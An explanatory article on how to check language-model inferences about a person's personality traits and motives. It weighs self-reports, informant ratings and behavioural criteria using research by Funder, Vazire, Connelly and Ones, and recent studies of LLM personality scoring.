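# How to check AI inferences about a person's traits and motives without relying on self-report

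## Psychological profiles written by models, and the problem of checking them

A psychological profile describes, in statements or scores, what a person is like and what drives them. Psychologists have long built such profiles from questionnaires, interviews and tests. Large language models can write one using only text the person has typed. Researchers usually check the accuracy of these profiles by comparing them with the person's own answers to a personality questionnaire. That comparison assumes that people know themselves well. Research on personality judgement, much of it older than language models, gives some reasons to doubt this and offers other ways of checking.

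In a hypothetical case, Ruth has used a chat assistant for three months, mostly for work, such as drafting emails to her manager and scheduling a project, but also for a few questions about a dispute with her landlord. She asks it to describe her personality, and it writes "conscientious, anxious, driven by a need for approval". Ruth agrees that she is conscientious but denies the rest. She says she rewrites her emails four times because her manager is picky, and that anybody with that manager would do the same.

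Ruth has known herself for forty years, whereas the model has only a few hundred messages to go on. But the one description she accepted, "conscientious", is also the only flattering one. Her denial is evidence, but it would be stronger evidence if she had nothing at stake, and the same is true of her agreement.

### Traits, motives and measures

"Conscientious" and "anxious" describe traits, which the psychologist David Funder defines in *Accurate Personality Judgment* as patterns of thought, emotion and behaviour that stay relatively consistent over time and across situations. "Driven by a need for approval" describes a motive, which is what a person wants, either in general or in a single act. Motives are hard to check because one act can serve several of them. Ruth might redraft an email to win praise or to avoid an expensive mistake, and the email would look the same.

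Most research on traits uses the Big Five, five broad dimensions on which everybody falls somewhere between two poles. The glossary of the Bloomsbury textbook *Personality* lists the poles as neuroticism and stability (also called emotional stability), extraversion and introversion, openness and closedness, agreeableness and disagreeableness, and conscientiousness and carelessness. Anxiety is part of neuroticism. All of these terms are comparative, so calling Ruth anxious means that she is more anxious than most people.

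A self-report is a person's own description of themselves, typically a set of questionnaire answers. An informant report is a description by someone who knows them, such as a friend, relative or colleague. Researchers can use either as the criterion, the outside measure they check a judgement against.

Reliability is how far repeated or parallel measurements agree with one another. If the model read the same messages tomorrow and instead wrote "relaxed, indifferent to praise", the profile would fail this test, and no one would need to ask Ruth to find that out. Validity is how far a score reflects the trait it is named after, and high reliability does not guarantee it. A model that treats every apology as a sign of anxiety will give Ruth the same score every time, but the score will mostly reflect her manners. Validity also depends on how the score is used, since a conscientiousness score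 might be a good guide to who meets deadlines but a poor one to who keeps secrets.

### How to read a correlation

Studies of accuracy mostly report a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relationship) to 1. To compute it, a researcher expresses each score as a distance from the average, in standard deviations, then multiplies each person's two scores and averages the products. If people who are high on one measure tend to be high on the other, the average is positive. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) point out in *Common language effect size for correlations* that an average of products does not correspond to anything people can see, so they translate it into a probability.

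The simplest translation is due to the statistician William Dunlap, and East Carolina University's *CL*, a teaching handout, gives the formula. Pick two people at random. The chance that the one with the higher score on the first measure also has the higher score on the second is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians, provided that both scores follow the usual bell curve. For *r* = .30 this comes to 60%. So if a model's anxiety scores correlate at .30 with the criterion, and the model rates Ruth as more anxious than her colleague Tom, the criterion will put them in the same order six times out of ten. A coin would manage five.

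| *r* | Chance that the higher scorer is also higher on the criterion |
|---|---|
| .00 | 50% |
| .10 | 53% |
| .20 | 56% |
| .30 | 60% |
| .40 | 63% |
| .50 | 67% |
| .70 | 75% |
| .90 | 86% |

For comparison, the heights of fathers and sons correlated at .40 in data that Karl Pearson published in 1896, so a man of above-average height had a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height. A model would presumably reserve the word "anxious" for people with high scores. By the method of Liu and colleagues, with *r* still at .30, someone whom the model puts in the top tenth has about a 71% chance of being above average on the criterion, compared with 60% for someone it puts above average. Almost three in ten of the people labeled "anxious" would still be average or below.

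Funder's textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton) illustrates *r* = .30 with a higher figure, in which 65 of 100 people who are high on one measure are also high on the other. The figures differ because the 65 applies to two yes-or-no labels that correlate at .30, while the 60% applies to graded scores with the same correlation. Personality scores are graded, so 60% is the better guide here.

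A correlation of .30 is still not negligible. In a 1966 experiment that the chapter recounts, undergraduates sat together in small groups for 15 minutes without talking and then rated one another. Their ratings of extraversion, conscientiousness and openness correlated at a little over .30. Funder and Daniel Ozer, in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that even an *r* of .05, which is tiny for any single event, can have real consequences over many events. A company that sorts a million users by a profile with a correlation of .30 could gain a good deal from it on average, but for a single person like Ruth, the odds that the profile is right are only somewhat better than a coin flip.

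### The criterion problem

No instrument measures a person's conscientiousness or anxiety as directly as a tape measure measures height. A questionnaire records how people describe themselves, friends' ratings depend on what the friends noticed and remember, and a log of someone's deadlines covers one job under one manager. Each of these can be wrong, so when a model's profile disagrees with one of them, the error may be in either.

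According to Funder's W. W. Norton chapter, many psychologists avoided research on the accuracy of personality judgements from about 1955 until the mid-1980s, chiefly because nobody could say who decides which judgement is right. Some concluded that the question had no answer, since every check only sets one person's opinion against another's. Funder disagrees, and proposes validating a personality judgement the way psychologists validate a test, by collecting different kinds of evidence and seeing whether they converge. He illustrates this with the duck test, in which something that looks, walks, swims and quacks like a duck is very probably, though not certainly, a duck.

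In 1993, Funder and Stephen West proposed three criteria that have since become standard. Connelly and Ones organise *An Other Perspective on Personality*, their 2010 synthesis of 263 samples, around them. An accurate judgement of a person should agree with other observers' judgements, agree with what the person says about themselves, and predict relevant behaviour and outcomes. If Ruth is judged conscientious, her friends and Ruth herself should agree, and she should turn up on time over the following year.

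Any one of the three criteria can mislead. Observers may agree because they share a stereotype. A person's self-description may be vain or mistaken. Even behaviour, which seems the strongest evidence, can be hard to interpret. Ruth may be punctual because her manager docks pay, and a single late morning proves very little. Connelly and Ones regard a judgement that meets all three criteria as strongly supported, which is reasonable because it is hard to think of one error that would produce all three results.

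The psychologist David Kenny notes that accuracy research has traditionally taken self-perception as the measure of truth. He names Funder as the best-known proponent of this approach, which is a little odd because Funder also insists on behaviour as a criterion. Work on language models still relies largely on self-reports. In a typical design, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) has three models (GPT-4.1 Mini, one of Meta's LLaMA models and DeepSeek) estimate Big Five traits from interview transcripts, then compares the estimates with the speakers' own scores on the BFI-10, a ten-item questionnaire.

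Psychologists who study self-knowledge cannot assume that self-reports are true, since they are testing how accurate those reports are. According to the Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026), they typically compare self-reports with observations by friends or colleagues, or with performance tests. This is circular, because another literature checks observers' judgments against self-reports. *A consensus statement on self-knowledge conceptualization, measurement, outcomes, and changeability*, which 17 psychologists developed through several rounds of surveys and a three-day meeting, calls measurement a central challenge. The psychologists also agreed that self-knowledge is largely domain-specific, so Ruth could be right about her anxiety and wrong about her need for approval.

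A fallible criterion does the most damage when it shares the errors of the judgement being tested. Suppose Ruth thinks she is highly organised but is in fact about average. She mentions her organised habits in her messages, the model infers that she is highly organised, and she ticks "very organised" on the questionnaire. The model and the questionnaire then agree on the wrong answer. This shared error can greatly inflate the correlation between them. Suppose 30% of the differences between people in the model's scores come from the real trait, 30% from people's image of themselves, and 40% from noise, and the questionnaire scores have the same make-up but with separate noise. The two sets of scores will correlate at .60. If the questionnaire is replaced with a criterion that reflects the trait equally well but contains no self-image, the correlation falls to .30. Self-image alone would produce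 a correlation of .30 between the model's scores and the questionnaire, even if the trait contributed nothing to either.

Human observers also share errors. Funder and his student Melinda Blackman showed judges one to six five-minute videotaped conversations and asked them to describe one of the people on the tapes. Agreement among judges barely changed, from .24 for those who watched 5 minutes to .26 for those who watched 30, while agreement with the person's own description rose from .21 to .27. Funder's explanation is that judges base first impressions on stereotypes they share, so they agree from the start whether or not they are right, and more footage makes their shared impressions more accurate. A language model trained on what people write could easily absorb the same stereotypes. If a model and a panel of human readers both judge Ruth anxious from the same emails, their agreement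 is weaker support for that judgment than it looks.

### The four steps of an accurate judgement

Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model (1995) describes four steps in judging a trait accurately. The person must do something relevant to the trait, the behaviour must be available to the judge, and the judge must detect it and then use it correctly. Funder's example is courage. Someone runs into a burning building and saves a family (relevance). You happen to be passing (availability), you are not distracted and can see clearly (detection), and you conclude that the person is brave rather than that they went in to steal something (utilisation). A failure at any one step spoils the judgement.

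Ruth's friend Paul sees her at dinners, on holidays and in the occasional crisis, so he has plenty of relevant behaviour to go on, though much of it reveals little about anxiety. Talkativeness is an observable trait, one that shows in outward behaviour, but worry is mostly internal, and Paul isn't there when Ruth lies awake at night. A need for approval is hard for him to see for a different reason. It is close to an evaluative trait, one that is clearly good or bad to have, and people hide the bad ones. Paul's own temper may matter too, because friends hold things back from a touchy person, who then judges them only on what they choose to show. At the last step, he may like Ruth too much to draw an unkind conclusion.

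Ruth has the best access to her own feelings, because nobody else can directly observe whether she feels anxious. She is less well placed to compare her behaviour with other people's. In W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, Funder describes a traveller who meets a rude clerk at an airline counter, ignores the rudeness and walks off with a boarding pass. The traveller learns almost nothing from this, but someone further back in the queue who sees one passenger shrug and the next turn red and shout learns a good deal about both. People tend to see their own conduct as the natural response to the situation, as Ruth does when she says that anybody with her manager would rewrite an email four times. She may be right, but she has seen only what she does with that manager, and a colleague who has watched six people write to him is better able to judge. This is one reason why close acquaintances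 sometimes predict a person's behaviour better than the person does.

The language model is weakest at the first two steps, because it has only the text that Ruth chose to write to it. Funder distinguishes weak situations, in which people act differently from one another, from strong ones, in which social norms make them all act alike. An observer can tell extraverts from introverts at a party but hardly on a bus. An email to a manager is much like the bus, because nearly everyone is careful and polite in one. The topic matters too. In a 1984 study that the W. W. Norton chapter cites, people rated speakers after listening to recorded interviews. Their ratings came closer to the speaker's own view, and to that of close friends, when the speaker had talked about thoughts and feelings rather than daily activities. Ruth's three months of schedules and email drafts are mostly about daily activities.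 People may also turn to an assistant more often when something has gone wrong, in which case the text would show more of Ruth's worries than her friends see.

Text also leaves out voice, face and timing. *FriendBench* (2026) tested how well people can tell how familiar two speakers are with each other. The 94 raters who had only text scored around chance, and their answers hardly agreed. Familiarity belongs to a pair of people, so the result does not carry over directly to individual traits, but it is a clear case of social information that human judges did not get from text alone.

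Detecting cues should be easier for a model, which can process every word Ruth typed, but it may still use them incorrectly. *Represented but misread* (2026) separates these two steps in a different task, judging who had written a short chat message. The study compared how each textual cue related to authorship with how the models' answers used it, on an index where 1 is a perfect match and negative values mean that the answers used the cues in the wrong direction. After the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, most of the models scored between −.49 and −.61. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, scored between .69 and .78. The researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, so high scores were expected and show only that the information was present inside the model, even though most models' answers used it backwards. Whether the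 same happens with personality is an open question, but the result means that nobody can assume a model that detects a cue will also interpret it correctly.

Instructions can help a little at this stage. *Personality Auto-Scoring with Large Language Models Using a Realistic Accuracy Model* had models score interviews with 521 people, using prompts that included Funder's four steps.

In the job interviews (218 people), these prompts brought the models' scores closer to human ratings than plain prompts did. In the life-story interviews (303 people), the advantage mostly disappeared. The cues the models picked out overlapped moderately with those human raters had marked.

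Better prompts of this kind can improve only detection and utilisation, because the transcript is already fixed. Funder similarly complains that most efforts to make human judges more accurate try to make them think better, which addresses only one of the four steps. A judge can also gather better evidence, for instance by asking questions. An assistant could ask Ruth how she felt the last time her manager praised her, and it might learn more from her reply than from another month of schedules, but the reply would be a self-report.

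## What friends and family know that a person does not

Someone who doubts Ruth's account of herself could ask her friend Paul, though most people would expect his account to be less accurate. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Mehl asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people predict their own everyday behaviour and that of others they know well. They asked about 25 behaviours, such as arguing, commuting and watching television. The residents thought people predict themselves more accurately on 24 of them, usually by a wide margin, and saw no real difference on laughing. Psychologists have mostly worked on the same assumption. Of the studies in the *Journal of Research in Personality* in 2003 that assessed personality, 70% used only self-reports.

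### The self-other knowledge asymmetry model

Vazire (2010) proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model in *Who Knows What About a Person?*. The model predicts that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, and that others are more accurate on highly evaluative traits, such as intellect.

People judge their own hidden traits better than others do because they have more information. Ruth can feel her own worry, and Paul cannot. They judge their own evaluative traits less well because they want to be clever and kind, and this biases their answers. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire stresses that such motives can push self-views in many directions, not only upward. If everyone overrated their own intelligence by the same amount, self-ratings would still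 rank people correctly and correlate just as well with a test. The correlation weakens when the distortion varies from one person to the next. Vazire and Carlson add that some blind spots come from missing information, and they expect others to see more than the self mainly on very desirable or very undesirable traits.

For a trait that is easy to see and neutral, such as talkativeness, neither the person nor their friends and family should have much of an advantage. The two predictions conflict for traits that are both hidden and evaluative, such as Ruth's supposed need for approval. Only she knows how she feels when her manager praises her, but she also has a reason not to admit that she craves praise. Under the model, Ruth should be the better judge of whether she is anxious, although it is debatable whether anxiety is a neutral trait.

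### Laboratory tests

Vazire tested the model on 165 people. Each rated themselves and was rated by four friends and up to four strangers, and Vazire compared these ratings with how the participants did when tested. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she writes that people close to the participants often rated their intelligence and looks more flatteringly than the participants did, but still gave the cleverest and best-looking people the highest ratings. Self-ratings of these traits had almost no relationship to reality, because some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. Vazire advises trusting the person about their own mental and emotional life.

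Vazire and Mehl review three other experiments that favour informants more broadly. In Kolar, Funder and Colvin (1996), informants' descriptions of a person correlated at .44 on average with coders' descriptions of that person's behaviour in the laboratory, while the person's own descriptions correlated at .28. This means that if two people were compared on a trait, informants' descriptions would put them in the same order as the coders' about 65% of the time, and self-descriptions about 59%. In John and Robins (1994), participants performed a management task in a group. Their ratings of one another's performance correlated at .84 with those of psychologists who watched, but their ratings of themselves correlated at only .58. Levesque and Kenny (1993) found that even strangers who had seen people only briefly predicted their extraverted behaviour better than the people themselves did (.65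 against .39).

A weakness of these results is that the criterion also comes from outside observers. Psychologists who grade a management exercise see it from the outside, as the other participants do, and coders who describe someone's behaviour see it as an informant does. Anything that distorts an outsider's impression, such as a confident voice, can therefore distort both the rating and the criterion. People may also behave differently in a laboratory than at home.

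Studies that rely on people's reports of their own daily lives favour self-judgements instead. Spain, Eaton and Funder (2000) collected participants' reports of their emotions from moment to moment, and found that self-ratings of extraversion and neuroticism predicted these better than informants' ratings did. Shrauger and colleagues (1996) asked people and those close to them to predict events such as forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that falls flat. Six months later the self-predictions had proved more accurate, but they were checked only against the participants' own reports of what had happened. Both the laboratory studies and the diary studies therefore favoured judgements made from the same viewpoint as the evidence used to check them.

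### Four days of recorded sound

Vazire and Mehl wanted a standard that came from neither the participants nor the people who knew them, so they recorded samples of the participants' daily lives. They used the electronically activated recorder, a pocket-sized audio recorder with a small microphone that clips to the collar. It switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the wearer could not tell when. Eighty undergraduates took part, and 79 finished. They wore the recorder from a Friday afternoon to the following Tuesday night and produced about 300 usable recordings each. At the end they could erase anything they liked, but they erased almost nothing. Ten research assistants then listened and noted what each person was doing. Vazire and Mehl measured how much a person did an activity by the share of that person's recordings that contained it.

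Before putting on the recorder, the students had rated how much they did each thing compared with the average person. Each student also nominated three people who knew them well, and 182 of these informants, mostly friends and parents, answered the same questions online. Vazire and Mehl were able to score 20 behaviours properly. On average across these behaviours, self-ratings and informants' ratings each correlated with the recordings at .26, but the correlations varied widely from one behaviour to another.

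| Behaviour | Self | Informants (averaged) |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | .55 | .39 |
| Listening to music | .40 | .34 |
| Talking on the phone | .37 | .40 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 |
| Spending time with other people | .14 | .36 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 |
| Being outdoors | .11 | .05 |
| All 20 behaviours | .26 | .26 |

Most of the differences in individual rows are too uncertain to interpret. Only three of the twenty were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Students did better on arguing, and informants did better on attending class and talking one-on-one. The result for arguing is the least reliable, because the assistants heard an argument in only 0.2% of recordings, or less than one recording per student. They heard class in about 4%, or about a dozen recordings per student.

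There is better evidence that people and their informants know different things. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that a measure explains, so a correlation of .26 explains about .07. Adding informants' ratings to self-ratings raised the explained share by about .04 on average, and adding self-ratings to informants' ratings did the same. The average correlation using both ratings was .33. Neither source would have added anything if it had merely repeated the other.

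The recorder might have favoured informants, since the coders were outsiders too. Vazire and Mehl reply that an assistant who notes that the television is on in a half-minute clip does something very different from a mother who sums up twenty years. That is convincing for behaviours this concrete. Other features of the design favoured the students. They had described themselves just before the recording began and could have behaved accordingly, while many informants were parents or hometown friends who knew them in another setting.

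The larger limitation is that a microphone records laughter but captures acts such as showing respect or competing poorly, and it reveals little of what a silent person is feeling. The study therefore tests the asymmetry model only loosely. Vazire and Mehl found that informants were more accurate on desirable behaviours, as the model would suggest, but that a behaviour's observability had no significant effect. They consider this analysis inconclusive because it covered only 20 behaviours.

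Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, used the recorder to test the model more directly. They followed 87 people for two days, had assistants code behaviour that signals each of the Big Five, and collected ratings from the participants, informants and strangers. The effects were modest, and Beer and Vazire call the test preliminary. With 87 people, a single correlation has a margin of error of about .2 either way, so a study this size cannot reliably rank three kinds of judge on five traits.

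### Grades and job performance

Studies of school and work offer much larger samples. Connelly and Ones, whose synthesis covers 44,178 people in all, pooled studies that compared ratings of a person's traits with that person's grades or job performance. The figures below are for a single outside rater, so they are not raised by averaging across raters. The self-rating figures come from earlier meta-analyses, and the column gives a range for grades because two of those meta-analyses covered them. All the figures are corrected for measurement error in the grades or performance scores.

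| Trait | Grades: one other person | Grades: self | Job: one other person | Job: self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .41 | .18 to .25 | .29 | .20 |
| Emotional stability | .27 | .00 to .22 | .17 | .11 |
| Openness | .18 | .08 to .14 | .22 | .04 |
| Extraversion | .35 | −.02 to .08 | .11 | .11 |
| Agreeableness | .01 | .01 to .05 | .17 | .11 |

A worker's own rating of their conscientiousness correlates .20 with job performance, and a rating by one other person correlates .29. Combining the two raises the correlation to .31, so together they predict performance much better than the self-rating alone but only slightly better than the other person's rating alone.

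The results for emotional stability fit awkwardly with the asymmetry model, which predicts that people should judge this trait best in themselves because it is hard for others to see. Yet other people's ratings predicted both grades and job performance at least as well as self-ratings did. One possible explanation is that the best rater depends on what the rating is used for. A colleague may know better than the person herself how worry affects her work, even if she knows best how often she worries.

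The table's figures for other people's ratings rest on only four to nine samples per trait for grades and six or seven for jobs. The job figures come from fewer than 1,200 people, compared with 48,100 for self-ratings of conscientiousness. The two columns also describe different people in different studies. The .35 for extraversion and grades is especially doubtful, because the strongest results came from school principals, references and interviewers, while ratings by friends and classmates had much lower and sometimes negative correlations. Connelly and Ones suspect that principals mistake ambition for sociability. Principals may also have seen the pupils' marks.

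Oh, Wang and Mount (2011) reached a similar conclusion in a separate meta-analysis. They found that ratings by other people were twice as valid as self-reports for predicting job performance, according to the University of Iowa (2013). The two teams probably drew on many of the same studies, so their findings are not fully independent.

These studies usually measure job performance by a supervisor's opinion, so they use one observer's judgement to predict another's. Connelly and Ones left out every correlation in which the same supervisor had rated both personality and performance. That removes the most obvious form of the problem, but colleagues and supervisors also talk to each other. If the whole office thinks Ruth is disorganised, her colleague will rate her as careless and her manager will mark her down, whether or not she is.

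In *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?* (2012), Connelly and Hülsheger studied 97 people rated by 291 others and found that raters who knew a person only outside work still predicted job performance better than the person did. This counts against the objection that colleagues have an advantage only because they know the person at work, where performance is also measured. On that view, Ruth is at a disadvantage because she has to average over her kitchen, her holidays and her office, while a colleague can describe the office alone. Combining the results with earlier meta-analyses also showed that, except for openness, what colleagues alone perceived added nothing to what all raters perceived in common. Connelly and Hülsheger conclude that observers have "clearer lenses" and don't just see a narrower part of a person's life. The finding also weakens the point about office gossip,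 since Paul has never been inside Ruth's office, though he has presumably heard her complain about it. But 97 people is a small sample for a question this important, and Connelly and Ones, who cite an early version of the result, ask for a replication.

Vanity is at most part of the reason self-ratings do worse. Connelly and Ones also found that the two kinds of rating predicted a person's first impression on strangers about equally well (for conscientiousness, .25 for other people's ratings and .24 for self-ratings). If self-flattery alone made self-ratings less accurate, informants should have done better here too. McCrae and colleagues (1998) interviewed couples about questionnaire items they had disagreed on. The partners had mostly read the item differently or thought of different occasions, and they almost never said that someone had faked an answer.

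### How well an informant must know the person

Informants differ greatly in how closely their ratings of a person match the person's own. After correcting for day-to-day fluctuation in the ratings, Connelly and Ones found that ratings of emotional stability correlated with self-ratings at .54 for family members, .42 for friends, .18 for colleagues and .10 for strangers. For extraversion, which is easier to see, the correlations were .61, .51, .30 and .27 in the same order.

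Colleagues spend most of the week together, so time alone cannot explain the difference. Connelly and Ones attribute it to intimacy, since people tell a spouse about worries that they would not tell a colleague. Sharing private space also seems to help. Roommates' ratings of openness correlated at .60 with self-ratings, while those of people who lived in the same dormitory or house correlated at only .15. Parents have usually known a person longest, yet their ratings agree with self-ratings less than spouses' ratings do (.49 against .62 for conscientiousness), perhaps because they still see the person as the child they remember.

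Agreement with a person's self-report is a doubtful measure of a judge's accuracy. A spouse who has heard someone explain herself for years might well have adopted her account, so if it is wrong, the two would agree because they share the error. A judge can also disagree with a person's self-report and still be right. Colleagues' ratings agree poorly with people's ratings of themselves, but they predict job performance better.

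Agreeableness is a special problem because informants disagree about it even when they know the person well. Two relatives' ratings of the same person correlated at only .25. Connelly and Ones doubt that this is because people hide their unkind side, since they estimated that the average rating from a very large number of relatives would correlate with the self-rating at .91. Relatives evidently have the information, but each interprets it differently, perhaps because people find those they like agreeable. More raters would help, but more time with the same rater might not.

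How a judge comes to know someone also matters. Among strangers, those who had only read a person's writing or exchanged messages with them agreed least with one another. Two such judges' ratings of emotional stability correlated at .09, compared with .32 for strangers who had seen and heard the person behave naturally. The .09 comes from only four samples and 243 people, but it is a bad sign for any person or model trying to judge Ruth's anxiety from her emails.

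### Several friends are better than one

Two friends' ratings of the same person typically correlate at about .37 for conscientiousness. Much of what a single friend says is therefore peculiar to that friend. Averaging cancels part of it, and a standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between two single raters. For five friends at *r* = .37 this comes to .75. The correlation of a rating with any outside criterion grows with the square root of its reliability, so it rises by a factor of √(.75/.37), or about 1.4. If one friend's rating predicts something at .20, the average of five predicts it at about .28, although none of the five has any special insight. At the more typical *r* of .30, Connelly and Ones calculate, it takes ten raters to push reliability above .80.

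This is impossible with self-reports, because only Ruth can give them. She can answer the questionnaire again next month, which removes the effect of a bad day, but she will answer with the same view of herself each time.

The best-known finding about friends' ratings comes from *Your Friends Know How Long You Will Live* (Jackson and colleagues, 2015), which followed up on a study that had enrolled 600 people in their mid-twenties between 1935 and 1938. Most were engaged to be married, and their friends, including bridesmaids and groomsmen, had rated their personalities. By 2013 the researchers had dates of death for nearly everyone. Men whose friends had rated them as conscientious and open lived longer, as did women whose friends had rated them as emotionally stable and agreeable. Friends' ratings predicted length of life better than self-ratings did. According to Washington University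 in St. Louis' *Friends know how long you’ll live, study finds*, men's self-ratings had some predictive value and women's had little.

Date of death is an attractive criterion because, unlike a supervisor's rating, it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the person. But UConn Today's *Friends’ Character Insights Contain Clues to Longevity* reports that the researchers averaged ratings from five close friends, and Jackson accepts that averaging explains part of the friends' advantage. It is hard to say how much comes from their insight. The traits that predicted longevity also differed between men and women. Jackson suggests that agreeable, stable women fitted the role expected of wives in the 1930s, and doubts that a modern sample would show such large differences. Caution is reasonable, because across long-term studies in general, conscientious people tend to live longer but agreeable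 people do not.

Some health studies that Vazire and Mehl describe used one spouse per patient, so averaging across informants cannot explain their results. Rohrbaugh and colleagues (2004) found that spouses' ratings of how well heart-failure patients could cope predicted survival over the next four years, even after accounting for the patients' own ratings. Smith and colleagues (2007) found that calcium build-up in the coronary arteries was associated with spouses' ratings of patients' hostility, but not with the patients' own ratings. Hostility is an evaluative trait, so this fits the asymmetry model. Averaging cannot explain the job figures either, because Connelly and Ones had adjusted them to a single rater. In the sound-recorder study, one friend's ratings alone reached .23, close to the .26 for the combined informants.

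The remaining worry is that people choose their informants. Ruth would nominate Paul and not the neighbour she fell out with. In Vazire's research this did little harm, because friends rated everyone generously but still ranked people sensibly. It does more harm when some friends are more generous than others. If Paul adores Ruth while Tom's friends are merely polite, the difference between the two sets of ratings partly reflects affection.

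The evidence in favour of informants applies best to confidential research and less to job references, where more is at stake. Vazire and Mehl kept the informants' answers confidential and told the students that they would never see them. Mount concedes, in the University of Iowa piece, that a job applicant will not give the name of someone who speaks badly of them.

### Whom to ask about which trait

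Vazire concludes, in a project report reproduced on Grantome, that people know themselves about as well as others know them. That is an average over many traits, so it is too general for checking a particular statement about Ruth.

| What one wants to know | Whom to prefer | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Private feelings, such as how often someone worries | The person | Moderately. Diary studies agree, but they compare self-reports with self-reports. |
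| What worry or instability does to someone's work or study | Someone who knows the person | Tentatively. The advantage rests on few samples. |
| Conscientiousness at work or in study | Someone who knows the person, ideally several people | Fairly firmly. One outside rater does better on both grades and job performance. |
| Intelligence, good looks and other prized qualities | Friends | Moderately. Friends flatter, but they rank people better. |
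| Outward sociability, such as talkativeness | Either | Moderately. Recordings of daily life show little difference overall, though some laboratory work favours observers. |
| Everyday habits, such as watching television | Both together | Fairly firmly. Each adds something that the other lacks. |
| Agreeableness | Several informants, averaged | Weakly. A single informant's rating may depend on how much they like the person. |
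| Traits that are both hidden and embarrassing, such as a need for approval | Neither alone | An open question. The asymmetry model's two predictions conflict. |

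## Model profiles compared with people's questionnaire answers

Studies of language models seldom consult anyone like Paul. A questionnaire is cheaper, takes minutes and gives a number for every trait.

A researcher would give Ruth's messages to a model and tell it to fill in a personality questionnaire as she would, for instance by rating "gets nervous easily" from 1 to 5. Ruth would rate the same items herself. The researcher would repeat this with many people and correlate the model's scores with theirs for each trait. Some researchers instead ask the model directly for a score on each trait. Most use the model without first showing it texts paired with the right scores. This is called zero-shot, or "untrained" below.

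*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) reports an early test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored people's traits from their Facebook status updates. The models' scores correlated with the users' self-reports at .29 on average, ranging from .22 to .33 across traits. Earlier programs had done about as well, but only after training on large sets of posts matched with questionnaire scores.

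### Streams of thought and video diaries

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger agreement. Seven commercial models scored the Big Five for one group of people who had said aloud whatever came to mind and another who had kept a daily video diary. The models' scores matched the self-reports as well as, or better than, several established benchmarks. These included the agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by others, the agreement between questionnaires and ratings people make of themselves during the day, and the performance of purpose-built programs. Results varied by model, and the average across models agreed best with the self-reports.

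The University of Michigan's press release about the study, *Say what's on your mind*, reports more than 160 participants. It reports that the models' scores often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did, but later states that the study did not test how AI compares with friends or family. The two statements are compatible because the benchmark for friends and family came from other studies of other people. The release also opens by suggesting that AI may understand a person better than close family and friends do. That does not follow from closer agreement with self-ratings, because a model may only be repeating what the person believes about themselves.

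According to the release, the models' scores also predicted daily emotions, stress and social behaviour, as well as psychiatric diagnoses and whether people had sought treatment. How much this evidence adds depends on who supplied the information. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) used the same video diaries and describe how the project worked in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*. Participants rated their own emotions, impulsivity and stress through a phone app and reported their own treatment history. Doctoral trainees in clinical psychology interviewed them about symptoms.

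Outcomes of the first kind are also self-reported, so they may share the errors of the diaries and the questionnaire. The interviews are better evidence because a trained listener decides what counts as a symptom, but the listener still relies mainly on what the participant chooses to say.

Ringwald and colleagues measured psychological problems instead of the Big Five. Their 108 participants each recorded about 15 one-minute diaries, or some 1,800 words. Six models rated every diary from 0 to 100 on five kinds of problem, and the researchers averaged the models' ratings. The combined ratings had an average correlation of .42 with the participants' own daily ratings over the same period. Ringwald and colleagues compare this with the correlations of .43 to .45 typically found between self-ratings and informants' ratings of such problems.

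However, the average correlation with a questionnaire completed before the diaries began was only .28. The correlation with same-day ratings was probably higher partly because a diary and a rating made on the same day reflect the same events and mood. The .28 is the fairer figure for a claim about what someone is like in general, and it is almost the same as the figure from Facebook posts three years earlier.

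The models' ratings of negative affectivity, a tendency towards distress that is close to neuroticism, correlated at .54 with the interviewers' ratings. For antagonism, roughly the opposite of agreeableness, the correlation was below .15, and the participants' own daily ratings did no better. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't bring up their immoral or impulsive behaviour when they talk about their day, but will admit to it if asked. If so, the diaries would have given any reader, human or machine, little evidence of antagonism.

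### The 555 interviews

A group at Kent State University got much worse results from untrained models. It had interviews with 555 American adults from five earlier studies of stress. They included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, and first-year students. Of these adults, 518 had also completed the ten-item BFI-10 questionnaire.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models, none trained for the task, on these interviews in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*. The highest correlation between a model's ratings and the speakers' own was .27 for a single questionnaire item ("tends to be lazy") and .25 for a whole trait (conscientiousness). Every model's ratings for "is outgoing, sociable" correlated negatively with the speakers' own. Telling the models to reason step by step made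 little difference.

Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, then trained models on the same material, using four fifths of the people for training and the remaining fifth, about 104 people, for testing. The best trained model, GPT-4.1 mini, reached .72 for conscientiousness. Even a simple regression on numerical summaries of the transcripts reached .57, so the transcripts did contain information that predicted the self-reports. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found, in a large sample of written answers, that more customised models agreed more closely with self-reports and that untrained language models did worst.

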